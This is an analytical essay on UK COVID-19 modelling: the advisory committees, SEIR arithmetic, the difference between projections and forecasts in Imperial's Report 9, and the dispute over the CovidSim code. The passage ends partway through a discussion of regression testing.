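# Trust in scientists who make confident public predictions: expert overconfidence and reversals in the COVID-19 policy debates

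## The scientists, the models and the decisions they informed

COVID-19 is the illness caused by a new coronavirus, SARS-CoV-2. Health authorities in Wuhan, China, reported a first cluster of cases on 31 December 2019, and by the end of January 2020 the virus had reached the UK. Hardly anyone had immunity, no vaccine existed, and for most of 2020 governments' strongest tool was restricting how people met. Scientists advised the UK government and the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland on when to impose and lift restrictions. Much of that advice relied on epidemic models, mathematical descriptions of how an infection spreads through a population.

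The modellers' figures for infections, hospital admissions and deaths went into ministers' briefings and often onto front pages. Some of those figures proved wrong, and scientists and officials publicly reversed their positions on several matters. Most people who heard the claims could not check them. The question is what those people should conclude about scientists whose confident claims failed.

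### Restrictions and deaths, 2020 to 2022

The UK imposed and lifted restrictions repeatedly, and after the spring of 2020 its four nations often set different rules. The main dates below are England's where the nations differed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March 2020 | The government advises self-isolation, household quarantine and social distancing |
| 23 March 2020 | First lockdown, mandatory and UK-wide |
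| 4 July 2020 | England lifts most restrictions |
| 5 November 2020 | Second lockdown |
| December 2020 | Vaccination begins, while a more transmissible variant, Alpha, spreads |
| January 2021 | Third lockdown, with schools closed |
| 19 July 2021 | England lifts most of the remaining legal limits on social contact |
| December 2021 | The Omicron variant spreads and some restrictions return |
| May 2022 | The last restrictions in the UK end |
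| 20 November 2025 | The UK Covid-19 Inquiry publishes its Module 2 report, on political decision-making |

Within a year of its first confirmed case, the UK had registered nearly 110,000 deaths from COVID-19, according to *Disease transmission and control modelling at the science–policy interface*. The number of death certificates mentioning COVID-19 passed 200,000 in the summer of 2022. Omicron was milder than earlier variants, but it infected so many people that more than 30,000 died with COVID-19 between November 2021 and June 2022, by the count in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*.

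The Inquiry is the official investigation into how the country handled the pandemic, and its chair is the former judge Heather Hallett. In a statement on the findings, Hallett, in *Module 2 Report*, summed up the response of all four governments as "too little, too late" and called February 2020 "a lost month". She did not think the first lockdown a mistake. By mid-March the advice in favour of it was clear and compelling, she found, and it was the governments' own earlier delay that had left them no alternative. (She also cited a modelled estimate that locking down a week sooner would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England.)

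She mostly criticised the politicians. In her account, the scientific committees supplied high-quality advice at extreme pace. Her view carries some weight because the Inquiry took evidence from the modellers and from some of their critics. But she was examining how governments make decisions, and a sound advisory system can still pass on an inaccurate figure.

### The committees and the university groups

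Two officials relayed the scientists' advice to the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson. Patrick Vallance, a clinical academic, was the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, and Chris Whitty, an epidemiologist and infectious disease physician, was the Chief Medical Officer for England. They co-chaired SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, which advises the government but does not make policy. SAGE has no standing members, so its chairs choose experts for each emergency. It first met about the new virus on 22 January 2020. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, counted 105 meetings up to February 2022, with contributions from more than 350 scientists, most of them unpaid.

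The modelling came from the Scientific Pandemic Influenza Group on Modelling, Operational sub-group (SPI-M-O). It held its first COVID-19 meeting on 27 January 2020, met at least weekly for the rest of that year, and grew to around 50 modellers from universities and Public Health England, the agency then responsible for health protection. Brooks-Pollock, Danon and colleagues, who contributed to the group, report these figures in *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK* (2021).

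Four university teams matter most to the later disputes. At Imperial College London, Neil Ferguson directed a research centre of more than 150 staff and students. Ferguson (2023) told the Inquiry in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* that five people worked on the centre's first estimate of the size of the Wuhan outbreak and that about 80 were contributing by mid-March. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, and John Edmunds worked at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. Matt Keeling worked at the University of Warwick. The fourth team was at Cambridge and had close ties to Public Health England. The devolved governments had no models of their own at first, so officials in Wales took about 5% of the UK figures.

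Some of these teams had more influence than others. Leon Danon, a Bristol modeller who sat on SPI-M-O, told the Inquiry that Imperial and the London School dominated the group, and that its advice was less robust as a result. An official technical report on the pandemic gives part of the reason in *Chapter 5*, on modelling: larger teams could move people onto the new virus quickly and smaller ones could not. As a result, fewer people outside each team scrutinised its results in the early weeks, when the largest decisions had to be made, than later.

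### From a question to a number in the news

Work usually began with a question from government, such as how reopening schools might affect hospital admissions. Civil servants in SPI-M-O's secretariat worked with its chairs to turn this into a question that could be modelled. At least two teams, and nearly always three or more, then worked on it independently, so that comparing their results might reveal a coding error or an odd assumption in one model. SPI-M-O debated the results and wrote a consensus statement for SAGE. For most questions, the chairs chose to draw conclusions from comparing the models rather than averaging them. From about May 2020, however, the group combined the output of at least three models, and often more than ten, into a single range for its weekly estimate of how fast the virus was spreading.

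SAGE considered the statement alongside evidence from other disciplines. Vallance and Whitty signed off its minutes, which were circulated within government as the official advice, and also briefed the Prime Minister in person. The preference for one agreed view goes back to Deirdre Hine, who recommended in her 2010 review of the swine flu response that governments receive a single rounded statement. Medley told the Inquiry that reaching consensus took two days at most. A side effect was that Ferguson, the country's best-known modeller, had by his own account no meeting or discussion with ministers, written or oral, at any point in the pandemic.

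One example of this route comes from early March 2020. In SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on 2019 novel coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020), dated 2 March, the modellers gave their view of the speed of spread, the death rate among known cases and the reasonable worst case, a severe but plausible scenario used for planning. They thought it "highly likely" that the virus was already spreading within the UK. SAGE was discussing the statement by 3 March, according to *Domesticating models*, and the Department of Health published its first Coronavirus Action Plan that same day.

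Scientists heard much less back from the government. James Rubin, who chaired SAGE's behavioural science subgroup, told the Inquiry that its advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole". Edmunds said that SPI-M-O was slow to model lockdowns in detail because in early March he was unsure whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. So which options had numerical estimates depended partly on scientists' guesses about politics.

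The public learned about the modelling through other channels. Vallance and Whitty stood beside ministers at televised press conferences. SPI-M-O's consensus statements began to appear on the government's website during the first wave, but its minutes did not, according to *Science and policy in extremis*. University teams also published under their own names. The most famous of these papers, Report 9, which Ferguson's team released on 16 March 2020, estimated roughly 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody took any action against the virus. Ministers could also listen to people outside the advisory system. On 20 September 2020, Johnson held a meeting to hear from scientists who disagreed with the prevailing advice, including Carl Heneghan of Oxford, as well as from Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist.

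### How an epidemic model works

Modern epidemic models descend from work that Kermack and McKendrick did in the 1920s. A common type sorts the population into four states: susceptible (S), exposed (E), infectious (I) and recovered (R). People in the exposed state have caught the virus but cannot yet pass it on. The initials give the SEIR model its name. Each day the model moves people along the chain:

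- from S to E: β × I × S/N people
- from E to I: σ × E people
- from I to R: γ × I people

N is the whole population. β is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. The average stay in the exposed state is 1/σ days, and the average infectious period is 1/γ days.

In a hypothetical city of a million people, 1,000 are infectious. Each infects 0.6 others a day and stays infectious for five days, and the exposed state lasts three days. On the first day, about 600 people catch the virus and move from susceptible (S) to exposed (E). A third of those already in E become infectious, and 200 of the infectious recover. The calculation is repeated each day from the new totals, and the daily results form the epidemic curve.

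The reproduction number, also written R, is the average number of people one infected person infects. In the city it starts at 0.6 × 5 = 3, and this starting value, before anyone is immune, is called R0. As people recover, R falls in proportion to the share of the city still susceptible. Once two-thirds have had the virus, R reaches 3 × 1/3 = 1 and infections stop growing. Restrictions lower β instead. If everyone halves their contacts, R drops from 3 to 1.5, and the epidemic still grows, but more slowly.

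The modeller must estimate or assume how much a given measure cuts contacts. A compartmental model like this one has to treat school closures and home working alike, as a reduction in contacts. Individual-based models simulate each person, with a household and a school or workplace, so they can represent each measure separately, but they need far more computing and tend to need more assumptions. CovidSim, the Imperial program behind Report 9, is an individual-based model. Models of both types usually hold people's behaviour constant except where policy changes it. People also changed their behaviour when they grew frightened or relaxed, and Ferguson acknowledges that very few models try to predict this, because nobody has a good quantitative understanding of it.

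### Doubling times and delays

While nearly everyone is susceptible, infections grow exponentially, meaning the time they take to double stays the same. In the invented city, this doubling time is about four days. With a doubling time of three to four days, infections double about twice a week, growing roughly fourfold. A thousand infections become 4,000 after one week and 256,000 after four. Small errors in the doubling time make a large difference. If it is three days, infections multiply by five each week, but if it is six days, they multiply by only a little over two. Brooks-Pollock and colleagues point out that with a three-day doubling time, a country that doubled its hospital beds overnight would gain three days.

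They also work out how long it takes to undo a relaxation of the rules. In the simplest models, the growth rate of infections is proportional to R − 1. Suppose R is 2 while people mix freely and 0.8 under lockdown. R − 1 is then 1 during free mixing and −0.2 under lockdown, so infections fall at a fifth of the rate at which they rose, and each day of free mixing takes five days of lockdown to reverse. Modellers faced this problem when ministers considered relaxing the rules for Christmas 2020.

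Modellers estimate deaths by multiplying the number of infections by the infection fatality rate, the share of all infected people, tested or not, who die. This rate is hard to estimate early in an epidemic, because testing finds mainly the sick and misses the mild cases. In February 2020, modellers based some of their first estimates on an outbreak aboard the Diamond Princess, a cruise ship.

Deaths also lag infections, typically by about three weeks. If the infection fatality rate is 1% and ten people die today, about 1,000 people caught the virus on a single day three weeks ago. If daily infections have quadrupled every week since, 64,000 people are catching it today, and about 640 of them will die whatever the government does now.

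In March 2020 Whitty estimated how soon London would run out of intensive care beds. His paper to the Prime Minister of 18 March, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), gave a figure of fifteen days, assuming that the measures of 16 March had no effect. London had 800 intensive care beds, with more than 100 occupied, and going from 100 to 800 takes three doublings of five days each. On 20 March, three days before the lockdown, SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020) put the doubling time of intensive care cases at three to five days. By the same calculation, the beds would fill in nine to fifteen days. The modellers thought it very likely that London would run out by the end of the month even if ministers acted that day, because new measures would take two to three weeks to affect admissions.

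## Projections and forecasts: what would show a model to be wrong

Chris Whitty told the Prime Minister that London's intensive care beds might last fifteen days if the measures of 16 March had no effect. If the beds had lasted two months, his arithmetic could still have been sound, because the measures might have worked. Most of the well-known numbers of 2020 came with a similar condition. Anyone who wants to say that a modeller failed has to know first what kind of claim the modeller made and what could have counted against it.

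### Four kinds of claim

A forecast states what will happen, with a probability or a range. Suppose a hospital forecasts a 90% chance that between 800 and 1,200 patients will arrive next week. If 1,500 arrive, that counts directly against the forecast. One miss is weak evidence, since the hospital expected to miss one week in ten. If it misses four weeks in ten, its ranges are too narrow. Ferguson told the Inquiry that epidemic forecasts usually reach only a few weeks ahead, because changes in behaviour and policy make anything later hard to predict.

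A projection, or scenario, states what would happen if certain assumptions held. It has the form "if A, then B", so it is refuted only if A happens and B does not. If A never happens, the outcome is not evidence either way. A projection becomes a forecast if the scientist also says that A will happen. Ferguson describes this as the difference between "what if" and "what will" questions, and adds that governments hardly ever do exactly what the modellers assumed. So A is nearly always slightly false, and somebody has to judge whether it was close enough to what happened for a fair comparison.

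A reasonable worst case is a projection that planners choose for its severity. An outcome more severe than the projection counts against it, as does evidence that its assumptions were never plausible. A much milder outcome does not, since nobody called the worst case likely. Even the people who produce such a projection may claim little accuracy for it. After a Channel 4 documentary reported a worst case of 500,000 deaths, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Response to Channel 4 Dispatches* (2020) said it was impossible to model such a case "with any degree of precision", because so much depends on the timing of policy and on how people behave.

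The label "worst case" can also mislead. In early March 2020 SAGE adopted an infection fatality rate of 1% as its worst case and advised that the true rate was probably lower. Ferguson thought 1% was the likely value and said so at several meetings, and later studies of the first wave found a rate of about 1%. Ferguson (2023), in *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, points out that people take a worst case to be unlikely almost by definition. He thinks this may have contributed to the government's gradual approach.

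A counterfactual estimate is a model's estimate of what would have happened if something in the past had been different. Ferguson made one when he said, as The London Economic reported, that locking down a week earlier would have cut the death toll by at least half. He reasoned that the epidemic had been doubling every three to four days, so there were only a fifth to a third as many infections a week earlier. No outcome can contradict this estimate, because the earlier lockdown never happened. Evidence against it has to be indirect, such as signs that infections were already slowing before 23 March, or countries that reversed their epidemics without a lockdown. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2025) looks for such evidence by reanalysing several European countries to examine whether reversing a wave required full stay-at-home orders.

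### The inputs and results of Report 9

*Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) adapted a simulation that Ferguson and others had developed for pandemic influenza. In the simulation, about a third of infections happen at home, a third at school or work and a third in the wider community.

The team set R0 at 2.4, based on the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. They used an infection fatality rate of 0.9%, which they derived from Chinese cases and adjusted to the ages of the British population. Their 95% credible interval, the range they thought 95% likely to contain the true rate, ran from 0.4% to 1.4%. They assumed that 4.4% of infected people would need hospital treatment, that 30% of those would need critical care, and that half of the critical care patients would die.

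The simulation used these inputs to model three kinds of scenario. In the first, nobody responds to the virus, about 81% of the population catches it, and about 510,000 people die in Great Britain. A hand calculation gives a similar death toll, since 81% of 65 million people is about 53 million infections, and 0.9% of those is about 475,000 deaths. The simulation applies a separate fatality rate to each age group and produces a slightly higher figure. The second kind of scenario is mitigation, which slows the epidemic but leaves R above 1. The third is suppression, which pushes R below 1 to keep infections low until a vaccine arrives.

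| Scenario, with R0 at 2.4 | Measures | Deaths in Great Britain | Peak critical care demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| No response | None, and nobody changes their behaviour | 510,000 | 180,000 beds |
| Best mitigation | Isolation of cases, household quarantine, and distancing by the over-70s, for three to four months | About 250,000 | At least 8 times capacity |
| Suppression with schools open | Isolation of cases, household quarantine, and distancing by everyone | 85,000 to 98,000 | 9,700 to 11,000 beds |
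| Suppression with schools closed | The same, with schools and universities closed | 8,700 to 39,000 | 1,200 to 4,900 beds |

Capacity was about 5,000 beds, including those that hospitals could add in an emergency. The suppression totals cover two years. In those runs, general distancing and school closures started when weekly admissions to intensive care passed a trigger, and stopped when admissions fell to a quarter of it. The ranges in the table come from varying that trigger between 60 and 400 admissions. With all the measures in the package, distancing was in force 71% to 78% of the time.

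Closing schools did not help in every scenario. When Ferguson and colleagues added school closures to the best mitigation package in their model, the peak fell slightly further, but the package prevented only about 30% of deaths instead of about half. Temporary measures that hold infections down too well leave more people without immunity when the measures end, and a second wave follows.

The projected death toll with no response was less certain than the published range of 410,000 to 550,000, which came from varying R0. The team reported that their ranking of policies held for fatality rates between 0.25% and 1%, but they published no death totals for those rates. Ferguson has since explained that projected deaths are proportional to the fatality rate, and concedes that they could have said so in the report. Applying this rule to the team's own interval for the fatality rate, 0.4% to 1.4%,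 gives roughly 230,000 to 790,000 deaths, a range four times as wide.

### The late change in intensive care estimates

Ferguson and colleagues wrote that they had concluded against mitigation in the UK "only in the last few days", after earlier planning had assumed half the intensive care demand. Ferguson explained the change to MPs on 25 March (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *UK science, research and technology capability and influence in global disease outbreaks*, 2020). On 1 March, modellers from Imperial and the London School had met NHS analysts and clinicians to estimate bed demand. About ten days later, data from Italy and the first British patients showed that the share of patients needing mechanical ventilation was roughly twice what the group had assumed.

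NHS England had meanwhile been working out how far it could expand. At SAGE on 13 March, Ferguson asked its representatives whether the NHS could cope with the admissions in any of the mitigation scenarios. They said no, by his account for the first time at a SAGE meeting. The next day the modellers adopted 30% as the share of hospital patients needing critical care. Report 9, published on 16 March, called suppression "the only viable strategy at the current time".

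The change in one parameter does not fully explain the lockdown. Under the best mitigation package, demand exceeded capacity at least eightfold, so half that demand would still have been at least four times capacity. A summary paper for SAGE's meeting of 3 March, before the revision, had already noted that in the worst case demand would "still greatly exceed supply". By the middle of March, the NHS had also given a firm answer about its limits, and the government had decided not to let the epidemic exceed them.

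The revised estimate proved too high. About 3% of infected people needed hospital treatment in the first wave, compared with 4.4% in the report, and patients spent less time in intensive care than the ten days the team had assumed. Ferguson suggests that hospitals' decisions about whom to admit may partly explain the shorter stays. He maintains that the conclusion about mitigation would have held even with a fatality rate of 0.3%.

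### "Half a million to 20,000"

At the same hearing, two days after the lockdown began, the committee's chair asked Ferguson whether he had a projection of deaths. He answered that deaths "would probably be unlikely to exceed about 20,000" with "effectively a lockdown", and could be substantially lower. He said the figure came from the report of 16 March and was not a detailed projection from the latest data.

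Within a day, Ferguson's answer was being reported as a retraction. The Daily Wire, an American conservative site, wrote in *Epidemiologist Behind Highly-Cited Coronavirus Model Drastically Downgrades Projection* that he had "offered a massively downgraded projection". On 26 March Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House's coronavirus response, told reporters that the British figure had gone from "half a million to 20,000" and that her team was trying to understand the adjustment, the Washington Examiner reported. Ferguson replied the same day in a statement, which the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction (2020) reproduced. He said that his lethality estimates "remain unchanged" and that without the interventions the UK would still see up to about 500,000 deaths.

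He was right, as the report's table of suppression results shows. For an R0 of 2.4 and a trigger of 100 weekly admissions, it gives 510,000 deaths if nothing is done and 13,000 with the full package. With a trigger of 200, the full package gives 24,000. The 510,000 figure assumed that nobody acted and the 20,000 figure assumed a lockdown, so citing the lower one once the country had locked down did not change the forecast. Some American outlets on the right made the same point. National Review traced the figures below 20,000 to the original report's runs with repeated lockdowns, and AIER, a free-market think tank, called the number "the same old estimate".

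The argument over the supposed retreat drew attention away from the weaker of the two numbers, the 20,000. That figure was close to a forecast, because the UK was in lockdown by 25 March, which more or less met its condition, and Ferguson had used "probably" and "unlikely" when he gave it. It was too low. He told the Inquiry that the suppression scenarios underestimated first-wave deaths because the UK acted later than any of them assumed. Intensive care admissions had passed the highest trigger, 400 in a week, by 22 March. He later put R0 in mid-March at 2.8 to 3, above the report's entire range.

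Some of this was visible when he spoke. SAGE had known since 16 March that the epidemic was further along than it had thought. For a late start, the report's table gave 39,000 deaths, or 48,000 if R0 was 2.6, and a cautious witness would have quoted those numbers too. Deaths after the summer of 2020 are a less fair test, because England lifted most of its restrictions in July, whereas in the model distancing stayed in force for most of two years.

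### Warnings that prevent their own test

The projection of 510,000 deaths assumed that Britain would do nothing about the virus. That scenario never occurred, partly because the projection helped to bring about measures against the virus, and some people who heard it may have stayed at home before ministers told them to. Philippe van Basshuysen and colleagues have written that models may "perform" a pandemic in this way, meaning that publishing a model changes the epidemic it describes. A warning that works therefore prevents the deaths that would have confirmed it. This makes the projection hard for the public to judge, because half a million deaths would show that the modellers were right, but they could attribute a much lower toll to people heeding the warning.

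Ferguson and colleagues called the no-response case "unlikely" from the start and thought it highly likely that people would change their behaviour without being ordered to. The gap between the projected 510,000 deaths and the real toll therefore cannot measure what government policy achieved.

People still use the Imperial projection to estimate how many lives were saved, including critics of the lockdowns. Wood and colleagues subtract recorded deaths from the projected half a million and get about 300,000 lives potentially saved, or 3 million years of life at roughly ten years per person. They put the cost at about £1 trillion in borrowing and lost output. Per year of life, that is more than ten times the £30,000 that the NHS's cost-effectiveness body usually accepts for a treatment. They treat the 3 million years as an upper bound, which is right only if the Imperial figure was not too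 low. If 790,000 people would have died without any response, the saving would nearly double.

In a paper for SPI-M-O's meeting of 11 March, Ferguson's colleague Steven Riley argued that once hospitals were overwhelmed, frightened people would cut their contacts enough to stretch the epidemic over as much as 18 months. He projected between 400,000 and 1.7 million deaths, assuming the fatality rate would rise four- or fivefold when hospitals could not cope. Ferguson doubted that fear would prolong an epidemic by a year or more, and he cites Bulgaria as evidence. It locked down early in spring 2020 and had few deaths, then lifted most measures and did not significantly reimpose them. In November and December 2020, excess deaths came to about 0.25% of its population, and the Alpha variant killed another 0.2% the following spring.

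Bulgaria also comes closest to a test of the no-response projection. The two waves together killed 0.45% of its people, equivalent to about 290,000 deaths in a population the size of Great Britain's. Report 9 projected 510,000 deaths, or about 0.8%. The comparison is rough because Bulgarians did take some precautions and Alpha spread more easily than the virus in the model. Still, it makes a British toll in the hundreds of thousands hard to dismiss.

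Later data can also test a model's inputs one by one, whatever the government did. They supported the fatality rate but showed that R0 was too low. Children under 14 caught the original virus less easily than adults, so the model probably overstated the effect of closing schools, especially primary schools. The fatality rate matters most for the no-response death total, because deaths rise in proportion to it, whereas raising R0 from 2.4 to 2.6 adds only 8%. R0 matters much more in the suppression scenarios. At the value Ferguson later estimated, only the most intensive package in the report could have been expected to bring R below 1.

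Comparing outcomes with whole scenarios is harder, because somebody has to decide which scenario a country belongs in. Imperial's later Report 12 gave projections for every country under several strategies. Sweden relied mainly on voluntary distancing, and Ferguson argues that its results should be compared with the suppression projection, because Swedes changed their behaviour enough to bring R below 1. That comparison is a reasonable way to check whether the model predicts the right number of deaths for a given R. But it can't show how strict the rules had to be to get R below 1, which is what most people wanted to know about Sweden.

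Ferguson also notes that Report 12 projected 20 million deaths worldwide under mitigation, and that estimates of excess deaths in the first two years range from 15 to 20 million. Report 12 did not account for the deadlier variants or the early vaccines, as he acknowledges, so some of that agreement must be luck.

### The Edinburgh re-run

Ken Rice, Graeme Ackland and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh ran the released CovidSim code and published the results in the *BMJ* in 2020. According to Scheuber and van Elsland's summary for Imperial College's news service, the Edinburgh team found that the code had produced good forecasts, including that prompt measures would greatly reduce peak demand for intensive care beds. The team also found that none of the proposed mitigation strategies would have reduced predicted deaths below 200,000 without an effective vaccination programme. Ackland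 wrote in a commentary that infections had fallen during lockdown and were rising again "just as predicted", and that the Imperial model had "proved remarkably accurate".

The summary comes from an interested party, since van Elsland co-wrote Report 9, but the Edinburgh group was independent of Imperial. The group's work makes it unlikely that the main results depended on something only Imperial's staff could reproduce. The quality of the code is a separate dispute. But a second team that runs the same program will also reproduce any flaws in its structure. Any model in which contacts spread infection will show cases falling in a lockdown and rising after it. The figure of 200,000 is itself a projection, for a policy that the UK abandoned.

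Agreement between different models is better evidence. The London School's compartmental model and the simpler model that Imperial used for Report 12 both gave results very similar to Report 9's, so the main conclusion is unlikely to come from a fault peculiar to CovidSim. This agreement is not evidence for assumptions that all the models shared, such as the assumption that people behave the same way until a policy changes.

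### Is "projections, not predictions" an honest defence?

Modellers whose numbers look wrong often reply that they published projections, not predictions, but their own language has not always supported this defence. Ferguson and colleagues wrote in Report 9 that "we would predict approximately 510,000 deaths", while the government's web page for the report carries a notice that the results "should not be interpreted as a forecast". Imperial's article about the Edinburgh study used the phrase "good forecasts". The defence is worthless if a number counts as a forecast when it comes out right and as a projection when it comes out wrong.

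Projections are even harder to distinguish from forecasts when they include probabilities, which can lead ministers to treat them as forecasts. SPI-M-O's medium-term projections gave a probabilistic range for hospital admissions and deaths over the next few weeks, assuming that R stayed constant. Ferguson cites these projections as an example of formal forecasting. A conditional probability is coherent, and anyone can test these projections against the weeks in which R barely changed. But a minister who wants to know how full the hospitals will be also needs to know how likely R is to stay constant, which the range does not take into account.

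The philosopher James Nguyen (2024), in *Confidence in Covid-19 models*, wants advisers to say more about what will happen, and he thinks the word "projection" excuses them too easily from doing so. Report 9 openly covers uncertainty about the values of inputs such as R0 and about which policy the government would choose. It contains almost nothing about whether the model resembles Britain. CovidSim in March 2020 had no care homes and no essential workers who had to keep going out, so its output could have been far off even if every input was correct and the government followed the assumed policy exactly.

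Wood and colleagues give another example in criticising epidemic models for leaving out most of the variation between individuals. If some people have many more contacts than others, those people tend to catch the virus early, and the rest are harder to infect than in the model. Such an epidemic can end with a smaller share of the population infected than the 81% in Report 9, and varying R0 in the model would not reveal this.

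Nguyen argues that the notice on the government's page fails in two ways. Readers can take it to mean that the outputs are reliable as long as the inputs are right. Readers who do understand that the model itself may be wrong learn nothing about how far wrong it might be, or in which direction. He compares a model to a map, and says that telling a minister it is only a map is no use if nobody supplies the key.

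His remedy comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. For one high-emissions scenario, its 2013 report took the range in which 90% of model runs fell, 2.6 to 4.8 °C of warming by the end of the century. The IPCC called that range only "likely", which it defines as a probability of at least 66%, because it judged that the models shared faults. Nguyen thinks the Imperial team could have done the same with their range of 410,000 to 550,000 deaths, by widening or shifting it, stating their confidence in it and giving their reasons.

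He acknowledges that SPI-M-O partly did this. Its consensus statement of 16 March drew on four modelling papers and described some outcomes as "very unlikely" and others as "likely" instead of giving exact figures. But it did not explain how the group derived these terms from the papers, or what probabilities they stood for.

One objection is that such adjustments let a scientist's temperament influence the projections. Nguyen replies that it already does, through the choices made in building the model, and that others can at least criticise a stated adjustment. Statistical methods can correct a model against observations, but in mid-March 2020 there were hardly any observations to use. Another objection is that the modellers had no time. He answers that judging a model's weaknesses requires no new data or computing, and that the Imperial team had years of experience with this one. He also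 considers the possibility that an adviser's job in an emergency is to prompt action, and that vaguer numbers might have been less effective at doing so. He points out that a wide range can still be frightening if even its lower end is far beyond what hospitals can manage.

Ferguson defends the modelling by arguing that Report 9 was meant to show the difference between mitigation and suppression, which required a scenario in which nothing was done. It did not try to predict two years of policy, vaccines and viral evolution, which he says nobody could have done. He compares this with projections of the average climate, which are useful even though weather forecasts fail beyond about two weeks. He left out spontaneous changes in behaviour because no validated model of them existed. In his view, Whitty and Vallance understood the uncertainties, and much of the confusion came from newspapers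 that printed the highest line on a graph as a prediction. By the time of the Omicron scenarios, this practice had led Vallance to publish a rebuttal.

This answer rebuts people who blame Report 9 because half a million Britons did not die, but it does not fully address Nguyen's complaint, which is about what an expert should do when no validated model covers the question. Ferguson preferred to leave behaviour out and say so. Nguyen would want him to give his best judgement of how much behaviour mattered and in which direction, and to say how sure he was.

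In private, Ferguson sometimes made something close to a forecast. At SAGE on 10 March, while mitigation was still the plan, he asked Downing Street officials whether they knew what an epidemic with 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like. He then emailed one of them, Ben Warner, describing the mitigated epidemic as "what is likely to happen". This was a forecast on the condition that the government kept to its own policy. He had been more guarded in public. In a BBC radio interview on 12 February, he avoided saying outright that the UK might see 500,000 deaths, for fear of seeming alarmist, and the interviewer did the multiplication that gave that figure.

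## The dispute over the Imperial computer code

From May 2020, British commentators attacked CovidSim, the program behind Report 9, as well as the report's numbers. They argued that the code was too poor to support any policy, and people who thought the lockdown was an overreaction took this as evidence for their view. The argument was confused from the start, because the critics used "unreliable" for several different faults.

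### Four properties of a program

A program is readable if another programmer can follow it. Its output is reproducible if someone else can run it with the same inputs and get the same results. Verification means checking that the program correctly does the calculation its designers intended. Validation means checking that this calculation matches what happens in the world.

Suppose a modeller wants each infected person to infect 2.4 others, but types 4.2. The program will be wrong even if it is neatly laid out and gives the same answer on every computer. Verification would find the mistake. If the modeller types 2.4 as intended but the true number is 3, only a comparison with real epidemics will show the problem. A program that only its author can read may still do exactly what the author meant, but its errors will be harder to find.

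### The charges of May 2020

Ferguson did not publish the code with the report. In a tweet reproduced in EPCC's *Better software, better COVID-19 research* (2020), he explained that he had written "thousands of lines of undocumented C" (a programming language) more than 13 years earlier. Staff from Microsoft and from GitHub, a code-sharing site, helped Imperial tidy the code, and the tidied version went online in April.

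On 6 May the website Lockdown Sceptics published *Code Review of Ferguson's Model* (Denim, 2020). The writer, who used the name Sue Denim, a pun on "pseudonym", claimed thirty years of programming experience, eight of them at Google. Denim's most serious charge was that the program gave "critically different results" from identical inputs. Denim also complained that it had no working automated tests and that many of its formulas had no explanation. Imperial had released a heavily modified version and was holding back the program Ferguson had actually run, reportedly a single file of 15,000 lines. The team was also adding new features, such as contact-tracing apps, to code it had not yet repaired.

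Denim wanted Imperial to retract every paper based on the code. Denim also proposed ending all funding for academic epidemiology and having insurance companies do the modelling.

Later that month the Telegraph took up the story, calling the code "totally unreliable" and "a buggy mess". David Davis, a Conservative MP, questioned what he called "secret and potentially flawed calculations".

### Random seeds and the missing 80,000 deaths

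CovidSim uses chance to decide, for example, whether an infectious pupil infects a classmate. Computers simulate chance by starting from a number called a seed and calculating a sequence of numbers that looks random. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so anyone who knows the seed should be able to repeat a run exactly.

A different seed produces a different possible history of the same epidemic. Luck matters most at the beginning, when only a few people are infected. If they infect hardly anyone, the epidemic arrives a week late. Modellers therefore run such a program many times with different seeds and look at the average and spread of the results, as CovidSim's developers told users to do in the documentation.

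This answers the objection that two runs differ, but not Denim's complaint. Denim accepted deliberate randomness and objected that results differed when the seeds were the same.

Denim's main example came from a team at the University of Edinburgh. Before simulating an epidemic, CovidSim builds a network that places its simulated people in households, schools and workplaces. Because this takes time, users can save the network to a file and reload it. The Edinburgh team found that using the saved file changed the predictions by about 80,000 deaths after 80 days, although the simulated country was the same.

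Imperial's developers first blamed multi-threading, in which several processors share the work and may finish in a different order each time. They said such small differences had "historically been considered acceptable" in a model that was random anyway. But the Edinburgh team saw the same problem when using a single thread. The developers then found a fault caused by an earlier change to how the program reset its seeds. After loading the network, a run used different random numbers from a run that had built it.

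Niklas Holsti, a programmer who analysed the case in an online discussion, called this an error but not non-determinism. He explained that each way of running the program had its own fixed sequence of random numbers, so switching between them had the same effect as changing the seed. If he is right, the 80,000-death difference shows how much chance can change a single run's death count by a given date. Much of the difference may be due to timing. An uncontrolled epidemic that kills half a million people in a few months can kill more than 10,000 a day at its peak, so two runs that peak a week apart could differ by 80,000 deaths on one date and still end with similar totals. Denim did not report final totals.

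The code also had some true non-determinism. One part of the setup code could give slightly different networks when it ran on several threads, according to a developer's reply reposted in the forum thread *COVID-19 CovidSim Model*. The developer described the results as statistically equivalent and said users could avoid the problem by disabling one line. Imperial later rewrote that step to run on a single thread.

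The developers advised averaging many runs, but Report 9 used one simulation for each result, as Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* acknowledges. Denim missed that the team was defending the program by recommending a practice it had not followed in its most famous report. Averaging also removes only the effect of chance. If a mistake in the code raises projected deaths by a fifth in every run, the average will be a fifth too high.

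### Missing tests and a missing specification

Software companies guard against such mistakes partly with regression tests, which rerun a program after every change and flag any change in the output. On 4 April one of the Imperial developers wrote that they "haven't had the time" to design a test that would allow for small random variation but still detect drift in the figures. Regression tests are meant to catch faults like the one with the network file, where somebody improved one part of the program and broke another without noticing.

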